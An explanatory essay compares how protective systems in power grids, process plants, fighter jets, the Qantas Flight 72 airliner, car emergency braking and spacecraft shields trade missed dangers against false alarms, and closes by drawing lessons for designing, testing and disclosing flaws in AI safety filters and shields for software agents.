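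On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio failed after sagging into trees, and their load moved to the Sammis–Star line. A backup relay responded to the heavy current and low voltage there as it would to a distant fault, and disconnected the line. The load moved again, more relays tripped, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

US rules now generally require that such relays not trip at 150% of the highest load the line may carry for about four hours, even when the voltage falls to 85% of normal. If that load is 2,000 amperes in the example, the relay must not trip at 3,000 amperes and 169,000 volts, so its setting has to stay below about 56 ohms. This limit makes the relay more secure, but the relay detects fewer distant faults.

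The blackout also shows that the harm from a false alarm can change from hour to hour. Losing one line normally has little effect on the grid, but when the grid is under strain, each needless trip makes the next one more likely. Some protection engineers have proposed letting any one relay trip the line in normal conditions and requiring two to detect a fault when the grid is under strain.

Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events that NERC counted in 2024, down from 46 of 70 the year before, according to RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that needless trips were by far the most common kind. NERC (2025) attributed 43% of the misoperations in 2024 to human performance, including 26% to incorrect settings.

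Equipment that protects itself can endanger the power grid around it. FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, notes that some generators connected through power electronics, such as solar farms, reduce their output or disconnect during a disturbance. Doing so may protect the equipment, but the grid loses power when it is already under strain.

### Emergency shutdowns in process plants

A safety instrumented system shuts down part of a chemical plant or refinery when a measurement passes a limit. It has a sensor, a logic unit and usually a valve, all separate from the controls that run the plant day to day. Engineers choose its safety integrity level (SIL) based on how much risk remains after the plant's other protection. If the plant needs the system less than once a year, SIL 1 allows an average probability between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 that it fails when needed. Each higher level divides both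 limits by ten, up to SIL 4.

The integrity level covers only failures to act. Many shutdown valves have a spring that closes them when the power fails, so a broken cable stops the plant instead of leaving it unprotected. This fail-closed design improves the integrity level but causes needless shutdowns. The international standard for process plants therefore also requires engineers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns.

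Lost production is only part of the reason. During a shutdown and restart, metal contracts and expands, workers operate valves by hand, and they may bypass alarms that assume normal running. If D is how often per year the plant needs the shutdown, P the probability that it fails, S the number of needless shutdowns per year and r the chance that one leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents per year is

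D × P + S × r.

For the invented designs below, we assume that the plant needs a shutdown once every ten years and that one in every 10,000 needless shutdowns causes an accident.

| Probability of failure when needed | Needless shutdowns per year | Accidents from missed shutdowns, per million years | Accidents from needless ones | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 550 |
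| 0.05% | 1 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.005% | 2 | 5 | 200 | 205 |

The last design is the least likely to fail when needed, but the middle one is safer. The table also leaves out how people react. Workers who have restarted a plant several times after false alarms may be tempted to bypass the system that keeps stopping it.

Plant engineers most fear dormant failures, which stay hidden until the protection is needed. One occurred at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, so the control room's display showed a constant level. An independent switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was nearly full, but its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. Nobody had fitted the padlock, apparently because staff thought it was only there to prevent tampering. The lever had therefore left the switch disabled,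 with no sign of this until the tank overflowed. The vapour exploded and injured more than 40 people.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Crashes into the ground often involve a working aircraft whose pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a US military media release, says these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of deaths among F-16 pilots.

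The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it uses GPS and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. On the F-16, the recovery rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up.

Its designers set three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

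Preventing a crash is the lowest design priority of an automatic ground collision avoidance system. According to the FAA VAIL project, the system does nothing unless it is sure that the danger is real and that intervening would help. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Pilots who get needless recoveries will switch the system off, and a sudden climb can disorient them.

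This ranking makes sense because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. An aircraft diving at an angle γ with speed v, and pulling up at n times the force of gravity, loses a height of roughly

v²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g).

An aircraft diving at 250 m/s and 30 degrees loses about 210 m of altitude in a 5 g pull-up. Before the pull-up it descends 125 m every second, so a system with a two-second margin would intervene at 460 m and interrupt every pilot who planned to pull up at 300 m. Intervening at the last instant avoids most of these false alarms, and it is feasible because the recovery is quick and its path is easy to predict.

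Auto-GCAS has a good record on the F-16. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reported a fourth confirmed save less than two years after the system entered service on the aircraft. *NASA Brings Collision Avoidance System to General Aviation* (Kamlet, 2018) reported that by July 2018 more than five F-16 pilots had credited the system with saving them. The FAA VAIL project says that F-16s have had none of the accidents the system is designed to prevent since it arrived. Counting saves requires a judgement about what the pilot would otherwise have done, so the absence of crashes is probably stronger evidence, although the claim comes from a project that promotes the technology.

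A system that does nothing when in doubt will miss some dangers and may do so without alerting anyone. If the GPS position is wrong or an obstacle is missing from the map, the pilot may get no help.

### How a protection system injured passengers on Qantas Flight 72

If an Airbus A330 airliner's nose points too far above the oncoming air, the wings can stall, so its flight computers push the nose down. Above 500 feet, they do so immediately.

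On 7 October 2008, this protection activated on an A330 flying level at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how the aircraft suddenly pitched down and threw almost everyone without a seat belt at the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

The angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is normally about 2 degrees in cruise. The aircraft had three units that measured it, and one was sending false values of up to 50.6 degrees. The flight computers used the average of units 1 and 2, after comparing each with the middle value of all three. As the ATSB explained in an interim report, the filtering failed in one specific sequence:

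1. A false value appeared, so the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. The false value lasted less than a second, which was too short for the computers to reject the unit permanently.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers went back to the current average, just as another false value was present.

The average of 50.6 and 2.1 is about 26 degrees, which suggests an aircraft close to stalling. The stall protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. Another function, which corrects a tendency to pitch up at high speed, relied on the same measurement and added 6 degrees, for a total of 10, close to the worst this flaw could produce.

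The flight recorder captured 42 false values from that unit. The computers filtered out 40 of them, about 95%, but each of the two that got through made the aircraft pitch down.

The designers had a good reason for the unusual filter. For most other measurements, the computers used the middle of three values, which one faulty unit can't distort. With readings of 50.6, 2.1 and 2.1, the middle value is 2.1. But the sensors on the two sides of the aircraft can disagree when the air comes from an angle, so the designers averaged one reading from each side, which introduced a rare but much more serious problem.

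The designers had been more careful below 500 feet, where the stall protection acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds. Airbus's simulation showed that the same false values would not have made the aircraft pitch down in that range.

The ATSB classed the event as hazardous rather than catastrophic and found that the flaw was within the probability allowed by certification rules. It was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, which is below the usual limit for a hazardous failure of 1 in 10 million flight hours. But a single event is too little data to prove that the design met the requirement, because the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 6 million.

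The same unit on the same aircraft had already produced a similar burst of faults in September 2006, but the aircraft flew on normally and a ground test found nothing wrong. Airbus and the unit's manufacturer said they probably wouldn't have received a report of such an event.

According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, Airbus fixed the problem by removing the 1.2-second hold and adding checks for readings that oscillate or disagree. If a unit fails these checks, the computers ignore its air data for the rest of the flight.

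### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. A US rule published in the eCFR, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires it on most new cars and light trucks from 1 September 2029. VBOX Automotive, which sells test equipment, says the rule was in litigation in early 2026 but the deadline had not moved.

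The rule puts avoiding collisions first. In tests, a car travelling at any speed between 10 and 80 km/h has to stop on its own without touching a stationary car ahead. Other tests use slower cars, braking cars and pedestrians. Manufacturers generally can't offer drivers an off switch, and any mode that weakens the system must normally reset when the car restarts. If the system detects that it no longer meets the requirements, a light has to warn the driver.

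The limits on false alarms are much narrower. The rule tests for them in two situations, both at 80 km/h:

- The car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in roadworks.
- The car drives between two stationary cars whose nearest wheels are 4.5 m apart.

In each case, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration the driver's braking would produce. A steady 0.25 g would slow the car by about 9 km/h in one second, so the rule allows noticeable braking but not an emergency stop.

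These tests are sensible because a metal plate can return a strong radar echo and a narrow gap can look like an obstacle. But they are run in daylight on a dry, level road, with no rain, fog or low sun and no bridges or signs overhead. Drivers often blame shadows and bridges for needless braking, so a car could pass both tests and still brake for a shadow or a bridge.

Two situations also can't establish how often false alarms occur on the road. Suppose a car brakes needlessly once every 100,000 km and covers 15,000 km a year. Its driver would notice this about once every seven years, but ten million such cars would brake needlessly 1.5 million times a year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 km takes about 300,000 km of representative driving without a false alarm.

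Complaints are therefore an important source of evidence. In February 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Honda cars after 278 complaints that they braked when nothing was in the way. Complaints can reveal a problem but not how often it happens, because some drivers don't report it.

Suppressing false alarms can be just as dangerous. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's developers had programmed a one-second delay between detecting an emergency and braking hard because they worried about false alarms. They had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever their software was driving. At 60 km/h, a car covers 17 m during that delay. The delay used up time that the brakes needed, whereas Auto GCAS can wait safely because its designers know how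 much height a recovery needs.

### Why a slower particle can pierce a spacecraft

The Whipple shield, which the astronomer Fred Whipple proposed in the 1940s, protects spacecraft against small meteoroids and debris. It is a thin sheet, called a bumper, mounted a few centimetres outside the spacecraft's wall. A fast particle breaks up when it hits the bumper, and the fragments spread out before they reach the wall. A single wall would have to be much thicker and heavier to stop the same particle.

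The shield is passive, so it has no false alarms and no threshold. Its main drawbacks are the mass and volume it adds to every flight, whether or not anything hits it. Engineers choose a design by comparing this mass with the probability that nothing will pierce the wall during the mission.

They describe the protection with a ballistic limit curve, which gives the largest particle that the shield stops at each speed. One might expect the limit to fall steadily as speed increases. It instead falls, rises and falls again:

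- Below about 3 km/s, the particle passes through the bumper in one piece, so a faster one does more damage to the wall.
- Between about 3 and 7 km/s, a faster particle breaks into smaller pieces, which the wall stops more easily.
- Above about 7 km/s, the particle breaks up thoroughly and may partly melt or vaporise. More speed then mainly means a harder blow.

Consider an aluminium shield with a 1.5 mm bumper, a 10 cm gap and a 3 mm wall. For an aluminium particle that hits it head-on, standard equations by NASA's Eric Christiansen give a limit, in millimetres, of roughly

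d = 4.8 × v^(−0.63) for speeds up to 3 km/s, and

d = 20.2 × v^(−0.67) for speeds from 7 km/s,

with a straight line between the two.

| Speed | Largest particle stopped | Result for a 3 mm particle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 km/s | 4.8 mm | Stopped |
| 3 km/s | 2.4 mm | Pierces the wall |
| 5 km/s | 3.9 mm | Stopped |
| 7 km/s | 5.5 mm | Stopped |
| 12 km/s | 3.9 mm | Stopped |

A 3 mm particle pierces the wall at speeds between about 2.1 and 3.8 km/s. The shield stops the same particle at 7 km/s, even though it has more than five times as much energy as at 3 km/s. An engineer who tested only at 7 km/s and assumed that slower impacts were easier to stop would approve a shield that fails at intermediate speeds.

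Testing is also limited at high speeds. Debris in low orbit commonly hits spacecraft at about 10 km/s, but the guns in most laboratories reach only about 7 or 8 km/s. Engineers rely on simulations and equations for impacts faster than the guns can reproduce.

### The fields side by side

| Protective layer | What its designers put first | What it does in doubt | Characteristic failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
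| Grid relay | Clearing every fault | Usually trips | Trips on heavy load, and the outage spreads |
| Plant shutdown system | A set probability of working when needed | Usually shuts down | A hidden fault disables it until an emergency |
| Auto GCAS | Causing no harm and not hindering the pilot | Nothing | Misses a danger that its map or position data don't show |
| A330 stall protection | Preventing a stall | Held the last good value for 1.2 seconds | Pitched the aircraft down in level flight |
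| Emergency braking | Avoiding a collision | Depends on the manufacturer | Brakes hard for a harmless object |
| Whipple shield | Few penetrations for its mass | Has no decision to make | A slower particle pierces it where a faster one breaks up |

The rankings differ mostly because of what happens after an intervention. A relay can trip readily when power has another path, and a plant can usually stop. A fighter pilot near the ground is usually competent and there on purpose, so a system that triggers readily would mostly interrupt good flying. An inattentive driver is less likely to recover alone, which favours earlier braking.

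### What carries over to learned systems

Developers of learned systems can also rank the criteria before they design the layer. Auto GCAS's order suits a shield for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping there may do more damage than the action the shield is meant to prevent. The relay's traditional order suits a filter for help with biological weapons, because refusing one harmless question does little harm compared with answering a dangerous one. An operator running both systems should therefore rank the criteria differently for each.

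A protection system's power to intervene also needs limits. On Flight 72, the sensor fault became dangerous because two functions could move the elevator and both relied on the same number. A shield for a software agent can be limited to pausing a task or refusing a call, with no power to delete files or rewrite code. A wrong intervention then delays the work but is easy to undo. If a shield needs more power, its designers can follow Airbus's rule below 500 feet and require stronger evidence where a mistake would do the most harm.

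Grid operators classify misoperations by cause so they know whether to replace relays or check settings. Filter operators could sort their known errors the same way, into wrong thresholds, policy gaps, missing training examples and broken connections. They should also record events that did no harm. The 2006 fault on the Qantas aircraft would have been worth investigating even though nobody was hurt.

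The ballistic limit curve is a useful warning for testers, who often try a filter on ordinary and extreme requests and then assume that it handles everything in between. Nothing guarantees that a learned filter's errors rise steadily with the length of a prompt or the amount of rewording. Testing intermediate values takes little effort and could reveal a similar dip in protection.

### Where the comparison breaks down

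When engineers calculate how likely a plant's shutdown system is to fail, they mainly account for random wear. A company can watch thousands of similar valves, count how many stick, and predict how often others will. An AI filter usually misses things because of how its developers built it, and extra copies don't help because they share the same design fault. On Qantas Flight 72, all three primary flight computers ran the same flawed software.

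No one can therefore know enough to justify an integrity level for a filter's judgement. The calculation is more useful for the parts around the filter, such as the servers, the connection to the chatbot and the alert to an engineer, because these can fail for reasons that have little to do with a request's content. An operator could reasonably state how often the filter is unavailable, but should report its misses separately and only for the kinds of case tested.

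Older fields have design faults too, so the contrast with them is only partial. Only 11 of the western grid's 53 misoperations came from relay failures or malfunctions, while 17 came from incorrect settings and 10 from errors that workers left behind. These fields still have an advantage, because a fault on a power line is eventually noticed. If a relay fails to trip, a more distant one has to clear the fault, and engineers can usually reconstruct what happened from recordings. A filter's misses usually go unnoticed, so its operator can calculate a comparable rate only from labelled traffic.

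Older fields also work with a shorter list of hazards. Plant engineers go through the equipment and ask what happens if each flow, pressure or temperature is too high or too low. The list can be long, but it is finite, and a sensor can measure each quantity on it. A filter for a general chatbot has to judge requests on subjects its developers never thought of. Of the five fields, emergency braking is the most similar, because roads contain endless variations of harmless objects. Its official tests also cover the smallest share of the situations the system meets. Limits on an AI system's spending or permissions are closer to a plant's pressure limit, so the older methods suit them better.

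The largest difference is that natural hazards don't target a design's weaknesses. If debris hits a shield at 3 km/s, a speed at which the shield is weak, it does so by chance. The A330's flaw caused one accident in 28 million flight hours because the pattern of false values that triggered it almost never occurred by chance. If an opponent had been able to produce that pattern at will, those 28 million hours would not have been evidence of safety.

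Publishing detailed accident reports is one of aviation's best practices, but it is harder to follow when a system has opponents. The ATSB could explain the flaw in detail because the explanation helped other engineers and gave nobody a practical way to repeat the accident. If a filter's operator publishes an unrepaired weakness in the same detail, the filter may miss more. The operator can still tell affected customers at once, share the details with other developers in confidence, and publish them after the repair. Unlike Airbus, though, the operator has to assume that someone may find the same weakness before the repair is ready.
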